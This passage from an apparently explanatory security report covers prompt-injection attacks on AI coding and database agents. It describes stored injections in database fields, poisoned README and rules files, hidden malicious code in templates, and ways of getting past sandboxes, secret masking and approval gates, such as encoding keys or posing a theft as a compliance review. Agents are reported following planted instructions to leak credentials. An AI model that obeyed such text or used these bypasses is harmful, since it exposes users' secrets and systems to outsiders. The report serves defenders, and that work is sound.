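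Willison (2025) cited the demonstration as an example of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He wrote that most such attacks depend on a user combining several MCP servers, but that Supabase's server could provide all three elements by itself. He acknowledged that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The same setting would help the shop less, because its assistant also drafts replies to customers.

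A Supabase engineer responded on Hacker News that the company had started, a few weeks earlier, to surround query results with text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them. The published attacks then stopped working, even against weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer called this a mitigation for an unsolved problem, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws. One commenter proposed a more fundamental change, in which one model context reads the tickets, another runs the SQL, and ordinary code between them enforces the rules.

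In September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stated that there were no reports of a customer's data leaking through MCP, and that row-level security remained "fully enforced". The second statement is not very reassuring, because the agent's role was exempt from row-level security. Supabase acknowledged in the same passage that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. It also accepted that its warnings to the model had reduced the risk without removing it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data.

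### Stored attacks on newer models and live products

In the Supabase demonstration, the agent had more access than it needed. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that set the agent's access according to who was using it. Its employee database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. When a user without the right privileges asked a question, the agent that wrote the SQL couldn't reach the private table or find out that it existed, so an attacker couldn't get the numbers by asking directly.

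The researchers instead put the attacker's instruction in the public table, in the department name field. They then had a privileged user ask an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. If the attack worked, the SQL agent read the instruction, fetched the social security numbers and sent a coordinating agent a request to send them out. The coordinator passed the request to a third agent, which emailed the numbers to the attacker.

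Each of the five models went through 3,000 runs with different attacks, questions and database sizes. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. Four of the models, including two reasoning models, were each vulnerable to at least one attack, but none worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Half of the attack texts were written without knowledge of how the database was organised.

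The access control worked as designed. It stopped the attacker from asking for private data, but it gave the agent full access whenever a privileged colleague was asking, even while the agent was reading text the attacker had written. Under the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, which would also have blocked access to the private table here.

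Wang and colleagues extended the testing to live products, trying 14 attack techniques on four open-source systems and two commercial cloud services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery. Their attackers could only type prompts or supply data, and could not alter the model, the system's code or the database software. The researchers report substantial vulnerabilities across these systems.

Some risks would remain even if the database ran only permitted queries. An attacker could piece together sensitive information from several answers that are each harmless alone. A data supplier could also plant a few unusual values in a column that links two tables. These values can make a query require orders of magnitude more computation, which slows the database for everyone else.

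### When a tool builds SQL by joining text

A tool that lets the model choose only one value is safer than one that accepts any query, but the developer has to build it correctly. A careless version of the tool that looks up a delivery date from an order number adds whatever the model supplies to the end of the query text. A malicious ticket could cause the model to supply an order number followed by more SQL. The database engine would receive all of it as one command, and the outsider could again do anything the role permits.

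This is ordinary SQL injection through a model, and the usual fix, a parameterised query, works. The database engine treats the whole value as an order number and finds no match, whether or not the model detects the attack.

The unsigned review *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* found this mistake even in sample code, the MCP project's reference server for SQLite (a small database engine). The project archived that server in May 2025, and according to the review, more than 5,000 forks inherited the flaw.

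Query parameters can't protect a tool built to run any SQL the model writes, because there is no fixed command to separate from the values. Developers usually try to restrict such tools to reading data.

### Filters and "read-only" modes

OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP server whose read-only mode checked that the query started with SELECT. But the database library accepted several statements in one string, so an attacker could put a destructive statement after a harmless SELECT.

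Anthropic's reference server for Postgres ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements during which PostgreSQL blocks any change to the data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server also accepted several statements at once, so the first could end the transaction and the rest would run with all the permissions of the login. The researchers used this to delete every table in a demonstration.

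Another researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day. But in August the npm package still had the flaw, and developers were downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

Other servers examine the whole query and reject dangerous operations, but it is difficult to list every dangerous operation. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* reports that the filter in AWS's Postgres MCP server missed a function that changes the settings of a database session. Forkast describes a similar gap in Postgres MCP Pro, which breaks each query into its grammatical parts before checking it but still allowed functions that read files on the database server. In 2026 the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only modes of 14 SQL MCP servers, according to Draxlr's *MCP Servers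 for SQL*.

A second flaw in the AWS server was more serious. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) warns that an outsider could plant a particular PostgreSQL statement in content that the server later processed for a legitimate user. On databases that customers ran on their own machines, the statement could then execute operating-system commands on the database server, even if the assistant had no shell tool. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

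AWS recommends a dedicated database role with minimal privileges as the strongest control, since the database engine enforces it regardless of the SQL it receives. Under such a role, ending the read-only transaction would not let an attacker delete a table. Datadog Security Labs found that an attacker could still set the query time limit to one millisecond, which would make other users' queries on the shared connection fail. Closing the connection after each call prevents this.

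A read-only role still lets an outsider copy whatever the role can read. When Pedro and colleagues tested their defences, a read-only role stopped the attacks that deleted or changed data, but it didn't stop a user from printing the table of users. Limiting the accessible rows prevented that.

They also had a second model check the query results for hidden instructions before the chatbot read them. It caught both of their stored attacks and added about 0.4 seconds per question. They considered it only a partial defence because an attacker can write text that deceives the second model too.

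## How outsiders' text reaches a shell or build server through the model

The second flaw in AWS's server was unusual because it let planted text run operating-system commands through a database. A coding agent normally has a shell to install software and run tests, so planted text can run commands there much more directly.

### From a README to a command

Suppose the shop's developer wants a page for returned goods and finds a free template on GitHub. The attack could go like this.

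1. The template's author has added a paragraph to its README, the text file that introduces a project. The paragraph presents a command as an ordinary setup step.
2. The developer opens the template in a coding agent and asks it to add the page to the shop's website.
3. The agent reads the README to find out how the template works. The harness adds the text to the context as a tool's output.
4. The model takes the paragraph as part of the job and proposes the command.
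5. The approval gate, the part of the harness that decides whether a proposed command runs, asks the developer or lets the command through.
6. The command runs with the developer's access.

A rules file can make step 3 unnecessary. These files contain standing instructions for a coding agent, such as how to name variables. Developers often copy them from strangers, and some harnesses load them automatically. Because the agent is supposed to follow a rules file, an instruction hidden in one looks more legitimate than the same instruction in a README.

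Issues and pull requests can reach an agent without a developer viewing them. An issue is a report or request on a project's GitHub page, and a pull request is a proposed change to its code. On most public projects, anyone with an account can submit either. Many projects respond to them automatically on a CI runner, a machine that tests and builds the code and often holds secrets. If an agent runs there, a stranger's text can start it, and the agent's commands run with the runner's access.

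### Poisoned rules files in 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often a poisoned rules file causes a command to run. They paired real rules files from a popular public collection with small open-source projects, then wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods attackers have used. They took the commands in these instructions from a library that security teams use to test their monitoring.

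The researchers rewrote any description that sounded hostile, removing words such as "adversary". They then used a standard template to present each command as a debugging step to complete before other work. Their test program, AIShellJack, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary coding task alongside the poisoned file and recorded the commands that ran.

The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the combination of tool, model and project. In their 2026 summary, Liu and colleagues report similar rates across programming languages. They also describe an assistant told to find cloud credentials, which began searching the whole disk, then switched to the user's home directory because the full search was inefficient. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is organised, whereas someone writing a fixed script might.

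Both tools ran commands without asking for approval, which made the large automated test possible. Liu and colleagues argue that many developers work this way. An approval prompt might have stopped some of the attacks. Turning off the terminal didn't stop them all, because an assistant could write the malicious command into source code that the developer would run later. The success rate counts commands rather than completed thefts, and some of the commands only collected information about the machine.

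These results come from mid-2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still can't reliably distinguish data from instructions, but they follow planted instructions much less often.

### How well newer models resist

The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts. The Fable 5 figure comes from The Decoder and the others from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

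| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison, so the GPT figure comes from a competitor. The nearest figure for Gemini is from November 2025, when The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack rates of up to 92% for a group that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the figures don't describe their current best models.

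Anthropic also tests coding separately, using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the text in response to what the model does. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety document published with a model, reports that these attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

A good result in coding doesn't carry over to all of the model's other uses. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

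A carefully built attack can succeed even against a model with an attack success rate below 1% on its developer's coding test. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) tested an attack aimed at remote code execution (RCE), which means running code on someone else's machine. When asked to summarise a project that contained only a simple README, the agent could end up downloading and running untrusted code without asking. In two of ten runs it inspected the code more carefully and refused, and in four runs Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted. Ten runs of one attack don't give a general success rate. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably harder to attack than Opus 4.8.

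### What a 1% success rate means

An attacker can keep opening issues on a public project until one works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts will all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of one attempt. The Space Lab gives a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt on Opus 5. An attacker would then have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and would need about 500 attempts to reach 63%. If the model were five times as resistant, the attacker would need about five times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which isn't much of an obstacle if a program writes the issues.

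Real attempts aren't independent, though. In Gray Swan's 2025 test, a single attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeed early and most later attempts are on the hard ones. The formula overstates the risk to a single well-defended target.

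It matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which target is compromised. If 10,000 developers open the same poisoned template and the average success rate is 1%, the attacker can expect about 100 successes whether or not the attempts are independent.

With Claude Code's auto mode safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, compared with a success rate of 3.7% without them. But by the same arithmetic, if 1% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 27% of the time.

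### Malicious code instead of malicious instructions

An attacker can hide harmful code in a part of a template project that the agent will run anyway, such as code that the test suite loads. This attack doesn't require any instructions to the model, so the model has to detect that the code is dangerous instead of refusing a suspicious request.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, built a system that automatically hides malicious code in projects. It monitors which code an agent runs during an ordinary task, picks a hiding place that a reviewing model does not flag as suspicious, and revises the disguise if the agent detects it. The researchers tested the system on four harnesses, each with one model, using code that sent out data, deleted files, changed security settings or installed a backdoor. The attacks eventually succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (72%). They succeeded in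 96% of backdoor cases, but in only about 55% when the code had to delete files or send out data.

The researchers used the 384 successful projects as a benchmark for 12 models. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code ran the hidden code in 25.5% of the projects, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 63.5%. These rates are far higher than those on Gray Swan's benchmark, partly because every project in the set had already fooled at least one agent. They are a poor guide to how often a newly poisoned project would work.

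Changing the model within the same harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around the same model moved it by at most 9.1 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a model for its safety before they choose an agent for its tools, which is reasonable advice for someone comparing the products they tested. But even the best models ran the hidden code in about a quarter of the projects, and a harness without network access could have kept the stolen data from leaving in those cases too.

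### Settings files that acted before the user agreed

A repository, which holds a project's files and their history, can include settings for the coding agent. Claude Code reads shared settings from a file in the project so that everyone on a team has the same configuration. Whoever publishes the project therefore controls those settings, at least until the user objects.

Check Point researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found three ways Claude Code acted on these settings too early, which they describe in *Caught in the Hook*. Anthropic fixed all three flaws before publication.

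| What the project's files controlled | What happened when a developer started Claude Code | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments | The developer accepted a general question about trusting the folder, and a command ran without a separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers | The command for starting a server ran before the developer could read the question | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
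| The internet address for requests to the model | Claude Code sent the developer's API key to the attacker's address before the developer answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

Hooks have ordinary uses, such as tidying the code after every edit. The original trust question mentioned running files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected another prompt before a hook ran, but their test hook opened the calculator immediately, without one. An attacker could have used a hook in the same way to take over the machine.

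A stolen API key could affect more than one developer, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its stored files. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download. They could also delete the team's files or run up its bill.

Anthropic fixed the hooks flaw by making the warning clearer. To fix the other two, it made Claude Code wait until the user approves an MCP server before starting it, and until the user accepts the trust question before contacting any network address. These changes are stronger because they work even if the user doesn't read the warning carefully. But they still leave the decision to someone who has just downloaded a project and probably wants to use it.

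None of these attacks depended on the model's decisions, so resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them. Attackers can also combine the two kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues describe a Copilot flaw in which instructions hidden in source files could get the assistant to turn on automatic approval in the editor's settings. The assistant could then run the attacker's commands without asking the user.

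The problem returned in May 2026. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that a downloaded project could run code after one keypress, partly because a later change had introduced a fault in Claude Code's trust question. On CI runners, it needed no keypress.

### The file reader outside the sandbox

Anthropic offers a version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs on CI runners. A project can use this version to review pull requests or sort new issues. The runner needs an Anthropic API key to use the model, and it may hold other keys for publishing software or managing cloud services.

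In June 2026 Microsoft described how a stranger could obtain the Anthropic key. Anthropic had already protected the most obvious route, shell commands. These ran in a sandbox, where the operating system limited what they could reach, and the harness removed secrets from their environment variables. This removal turned on automatically if the project let people without write access start the agent.

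The file-reading tool, however, ran outside the sandbox in the harness's own process, which still needed the key to contact the model. Linux presents a running process's environment as a file, so the tool could read the key from it. The attack had four stages.

1. An outsider put an instruction in an issue, a comment or the description of a pull request.
2. The workflow started the agent and added the text to its context.
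3. The model asked the file-reading tool for the process's environment, and the key entered the context with the result.
4. The model wrote the key somewhere the outsider could see it. Depending on the workflow, this could be an issue comment, a public log or a web request.

Two more defences could have stopped the last stage. Claude is likely to refuse to print something it recognises as a credential, and GitHub masks known kinds of key in its logs and comments. Microsoft's researchers got past both by presenting the request as a compliance review and having the model alter the key before printing it. Like the secret scanners that missed the database passwords, both defences worked only if they recognised the secret.

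Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open some sensitive system files, including those that exposed the key. According to Microsoft's description, Anthropic didn't move the tool into the shell's sandbox, so any other route to the key would have to be blocked separately.

Microsoft demonstrated the theft in its own lab, but its researchers had started investigating after they saw real injection attempts against several vendors' agents in public repositories. In one case, someone disguised an attack as a request for diagnostic features in a copy of a large documentation project. The project's AI bot followed the instructions and opened a pull request that added a hidden script to a page. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft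 believes the person was using the copy to test attacks before trying them elsewhere.

Microsoft advises maintainers to give each workflow its own key with minimal permissions and to follow the Rule of Two, under which a workflow should have at most two of untrusted input, access to secrets and a way to change or send things.

### The same weakness across vendors

Microsoft's case resembles two sets of findings covering several companies. The security researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account from April. In August, the security company Novee presented attacks on the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its researcher Elad Meged explained them in Help Net Security's *An AI agent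 can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the vendors' responses.

| Agent and researchers | What went wrong | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | The harness pasted a pull request's title into the prompt and gave the agent's commands every secret on the runner | Anthropic blocked one command that lists running processes, and added security advice to its documentation |
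| Gemini CLI Action (Guan and colleagues) | The agent read strangers' issues and could post its own API key in a public comment | Google accepted the report and paid a bounty |
| GitHub Copilot Agent (Guan and colleagues) | GitHub removed secrets from the shell but not from the processes around it | GitHub paid a bounty and said that it was exploring further restrictions |
| Claude Code (Novee) | The harness approved commands that looked safe, then published their output | Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
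| Gemini CLI (Novee) | The harness didn't enforce a configured restriction when a command ran | Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed which projects the tool trusts when nobody is present |
| Codex (Novee) | One stage of a job could write an instruction file that the next stage trusted | OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted |

All the agents in Guan's tests could read strangers' text, reach a secret and write somewhere public. The attacker needed no server, because GitHub delivered the instruction and returned the stolen key. In most cases, opening a pull request or an issue was enough to start the agent. With Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent, but the instruction was in a hidden comment that the maintainer wouldn't normally see.

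Copilot is the most informative of Guan's cases because GitHub had added three defences outside the model. It removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment, scanned changes for secrets and allowed network connections only to approved addresses. The shell could still inspect other processes that held the secrets. Encoding the secrets hid them from the scanner, and the agent then sent them to GitHub, which the network rule had to allow and where the attacker could read everything the agent published.

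GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that posed no significant risk, but reopened it after he used the program's own code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's security roadmap from March 2026 includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections from runners.

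Anthropic told Guan that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". He objected to its fix because blocking one command left other ways to read the same information. Later findings support his objection. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, read the runner's environment with ordinary file-viewing commands that Claude Code approved automatically, and Microsoft read it with the file-reading tool. Each fix blocked one way to read the key but left it accessible to the agent.

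Meged describes a similar sequence at Novee. Each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole he had reported, but also indicated where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without a direct connection to an attacker's server. SC Media describes one such route, in which the agent encoded the data in requests to an attacker-controlled Hugging Face repository.

In Meged's view, prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism", and the vulnerabilities were in the harnesses. A command that only reads a file is safe until another part of the harness publishes the result. He recommends checking again when one stage uses another's output. Yang and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the harness, which is compatible with Meged's view because they measured how often an attack succeeded, whereas he describes what a successful attack could reach. A better model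 would have made his attacks rarer, but it would not have limited what an attacker could do with the stolen keys.

### A real attack through a build server

Guan and Novee demonstrated their attacks themselves, and the accounts of their work don't identify any victims. GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, though some projects override this. The clearest case of real exploitation involves a related mistake that RyotaK (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026) had reported to Anthropic a month earlier.

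Normally, only people with write access to a project could start Claude Code's GitHub Action. RyotaK found that the access check also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account. Anyone could create an App and use it to open an issue on a public project. RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

The other problem was in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this option was risky and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions. But the job still needed an API key, and it published a summary of its work that anyone could read. An outsider could get the agent to put a GitHub token in that summary, then use the token to edit an issue that a trusted user had just written. A second, more powerful workflow would then treat the edited text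 as trusted.

Many projects had copied the example. Anthropic's own repository for the GitHub Action was also vulnerable to the GitHub App attack, so an attacker could have changed the code other projects were using. RyotaK reported the unsafe example on 17 January. Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and made the action ignore text edited after the job starts. It also began removing secrets from the commands that Claude Code runs.

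On 17 February, before these repairs were complete, someone exploited a similar configuration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the attacker obtained the token that Cline used to publish its npm package. They then released a malicious version, 2.3.0, which contained an unauthorised agent and remained available for about eight hours.

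RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He advises projects not to let people without write access start the agent, even when its permissions seem too narrow for it to leak anything.

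## How shell commands are checked before they run, and where the checks fail

A permission system like Claude Code's has to check a command from a line of text. This is difficult because the shell does a lot of processing on the line before any program starts.

### What a shell does with a line of text

A shell is a program that reads commands and starts other programs. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, handles a line roughly as follows.

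1. It divides the line into separate commands at semicolons, line breaks and other joining symbols. One such symbol, the pipe, sends one command's output to the next.
2. It splits each command into words at the spaces, except inside quotation marks. The first word normally names a program, and the rest are its arguments.
3. It expands some of the words. For example, `*.log` becomes a list of every file whose name ends that way, and a variable's name becomes its value. A word can even contain another command, which Bash runs first to get its output.
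4. It sets up any redirections, such as sending output to a file instead of the screen.
5. It starts each program with its finished list of arguments.

Someone who approves a command line is approving whatever it starts, which the text only partly determines. The same line can have different effects depending on which files exist, and there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. A short command can also hide a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a project's setup script, so that approving the command also approves any code in the script.

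### A script that builds its command from text

This problem is older than language models. Suppose the shop's maintenance script reports how much disk space an order's files use. It appends the order number to `du -sh exports/` and passes the result to the shell (`du` is a standard program that measures disk use). For order 1042, the shell receives `du -sh exports/1042`.

If somebody enters `1042; echo hello` as the order number, the shell receives `du -sh exports/1042; echo hello`. It splits the line at the semicolon and runs two commands: `du`, which reports the folder's size, and `echo`, which prints "hello". This is called command injection, and the person who entered the value could have used it to run any command available to the script's account.

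The developer can prevent this by starting `du` directly and passing its arguments as a list: `["du", "-sh", "exports/1042; echo hello"]`. No shell reads the value, so the semicolon has no special meaning. `du` looks for a folder named `exports/1042; echo hello` and reports that it doesn't exist. A parameterised query protects a database in much the same way.

OpenDev, which hosts open-source projects, shows the same fix for a script that tests a network connection. GitLab gives its Ruby programmers similar advice, because Ruby lets the shell run a single string as a one-line script.

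The Open Source Security Foundation warns in *pyscg-0009* that passing a command as a list of arguments, without a shell, doesn't prevent every attack. For instance, a program may treat a value that begins with a dash as an option. GitLab's sample code puts a double dash before a branch name so that git treats it as a name. Without a shell, the developer also loses wildcards and pipes.

That is a small loss for a script with one fixed job. But the model in a coding agent writes the whole command line and often needs those features, so developers instead add an approval step before the shell runs the command.

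### How an approval gate decides

An approval gate usually compares the text of a command with an allow list and a deny list, and asks the user if the command matches neither.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks a shell command against deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules. If a line contains several commands, each one needs permission, so a forbidden command can't get through by following a permitted one. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval when it can't fully parse a line or when the line is longer than 10,000 characters.

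Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands that it normally runs without asking the user. It does ask before running some file-searching and sorting commands that contain wildcards, because a wildcard expands into file names, and a file name can look like an option that deletes or writes files.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and a few simple joining symbols. Otherwise, it applies its rules to the whole script as one command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that in VS Code, a rule that appears to ban a command only makes the editor ask for approval.

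Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub addresses. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address or the address is in a variable. When an allow rule fails to match, the user usually has to answer an extra question, but when a deny rule fails to match, the command can run.

### How often people approve without reading

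The protection a permission prompt offers depends on the user reading the command. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently examine some requests more closely than others.

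Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results in support of making auto mode the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. But that doesn't easily explain why they became worse during a session, because it was also true at the start.

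People outside the software industry did better in a simpler task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. It may have helped that they had only 18 actions to review and saw plain descriptions instead of shell commands.

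Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules first, and its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They set 81% of their rules to ask them later, then approved the excessive actions more readily than the people who saw every prompt. Writing rules in advance therefore doesn't easily fix inattentive approval.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among careful code reviewers. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. The sample wasn't representative, but the results give little reason to expect that warning developers about the risks will make them read more prompts.

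*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line, which gives the user very little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user had let actions run automatically in 80 of the 105, and the prompt didn't make the effects clear in 31, with some reports involving both.

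Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to check the actual command and not just the agent's explanation. This is sensible, but hard to keep doing through hundreds of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts: a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or a setting that turns them all off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off.

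Users can also save an approval, which reduces the number of questions but has also leaked passwords. Anthropic reports that 43% of users have allow rules for interpreters such as Python, and another 5% allow any shell command. These rules differ little in practice, since a Python program can start any other program. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

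### What the checker allowed and what Bash did

Even an attentive user sees only the commands that the gate shows. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass these gates, 58 concerning ten mainstream coding agents and 113 concerning OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

Li then tested the command checkers of eight coding agents. Li gave each line of text to the agent's own unmodified checker, set to permit only reading, and to Bash, running in an isolated container without a network connection. Monitoring software recorded which programs Bash started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a line that had a forbidden effect in Bash.

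The attack collection contained 4,174 cases, all of which had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them. Li left out attacks that did nothing, because allowing one wouldn't have been a dangerous mistake. The table shows two parts of the collection and how often the checkers needlessly held up ordinary commands.

| Agent | Attacks using varied shell syntax that the checker allowed (of 405) | Attacks using permitted programs that the checker allowed (of 55) | Harmless read-only commands held for approval (of 161) |
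|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 80.0% | 0% (in a different mode) |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Continue | 3.7% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 70.9% | 23.0% |

Li traced the failures to 17 root causes. Seven were differences in parsing, five involved programs' arguments, environment variables or redirections, and two involved the sandbox or the classification of dangerous commands. One was a mistake in the order of permission rules, and the other two were default settings that allowed too much when no user was present.

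In a parsing failure, the checker and the shell interpret the same line differently. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use tree-sitter-bash, a library that splits Bash commands into parts. For one arrangement of text, the library treated a second command as an argument of the first, but Bash ran both. The deny rules were never applied to the second command, so even an explicit ban on it had no effect.

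Better parsing wouldn't help with programs that can do more than their names suggest. A sorting program can save its result to a file, and some search and text-editing programs can start other programs. The checker parses these commands the same way Bash does, and the programs do what their manuals describe. Every checker allowed some of these cases. Mistral Vibe had 15 handwritten guards for particular programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases.

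In Codex, an approval could also switch off the sandbox. The read-only sandbox by itself prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. After Li added allow rules for common reading programs, Codex ran 39 of the cases outside the sandbox, even though the session was still set to read-only.

This is partly a documented design choice. In OpenAI's rules, "allow" means running a command outside the sandbox without asking, and OpenAI (2026) describes using such rules for common harmless commands in its own work. But a developer who allows a program that reads files in a read-only session could reasonably expect the session to remain read-only. By contrast, VS Code's sandbox, when enabled, still restricts terminal commands after the user approves them.

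Deny lists did worse than allow lists in most of the agents. Li also tested a policy based on banning dangerous programs, using another set of 968 attacks. Roo Code allowed 70% of them, compared with 46% under the allow list, and Qwen Code allowed 87%, compared with 43%. Like the SQL filters, a deny list fails whenever it leaves out a dangerous operation, whereas an allow list only has to cover the work the agent needs to do.

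Li then ran the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced a forbidden effect, 14 of them despite restrictions Li had configured. The other two used Continue, which allows shell commands by default when no user is present.

In these trials Li told the models directly what to run, so the results show that the gates can fail, but not how often an outsider could get a model to try such a command. In a smaller test with the instruction hidden in a README, Roo Code produced the effect in five of five attempts with the GPT model and one of five with DeepSeek.

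Li reported the newly discovered flaws on 22 November 2026 and withheld the exact inputs to give developers 90 days to fix the flaws. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so users of those tools may not get a fix.

### ShellPlan: checking and running the same plan

Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, removes the shell, much as the argument list does in the maintenance script. It works in four steps.

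1. ShellPlan parses the line once and turns it into a typed plan. The plan records each program, its arguments, its redirections and the order in which everything runs, with each part labelled by its role. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash's syntax and refuses to run anything else without approval.
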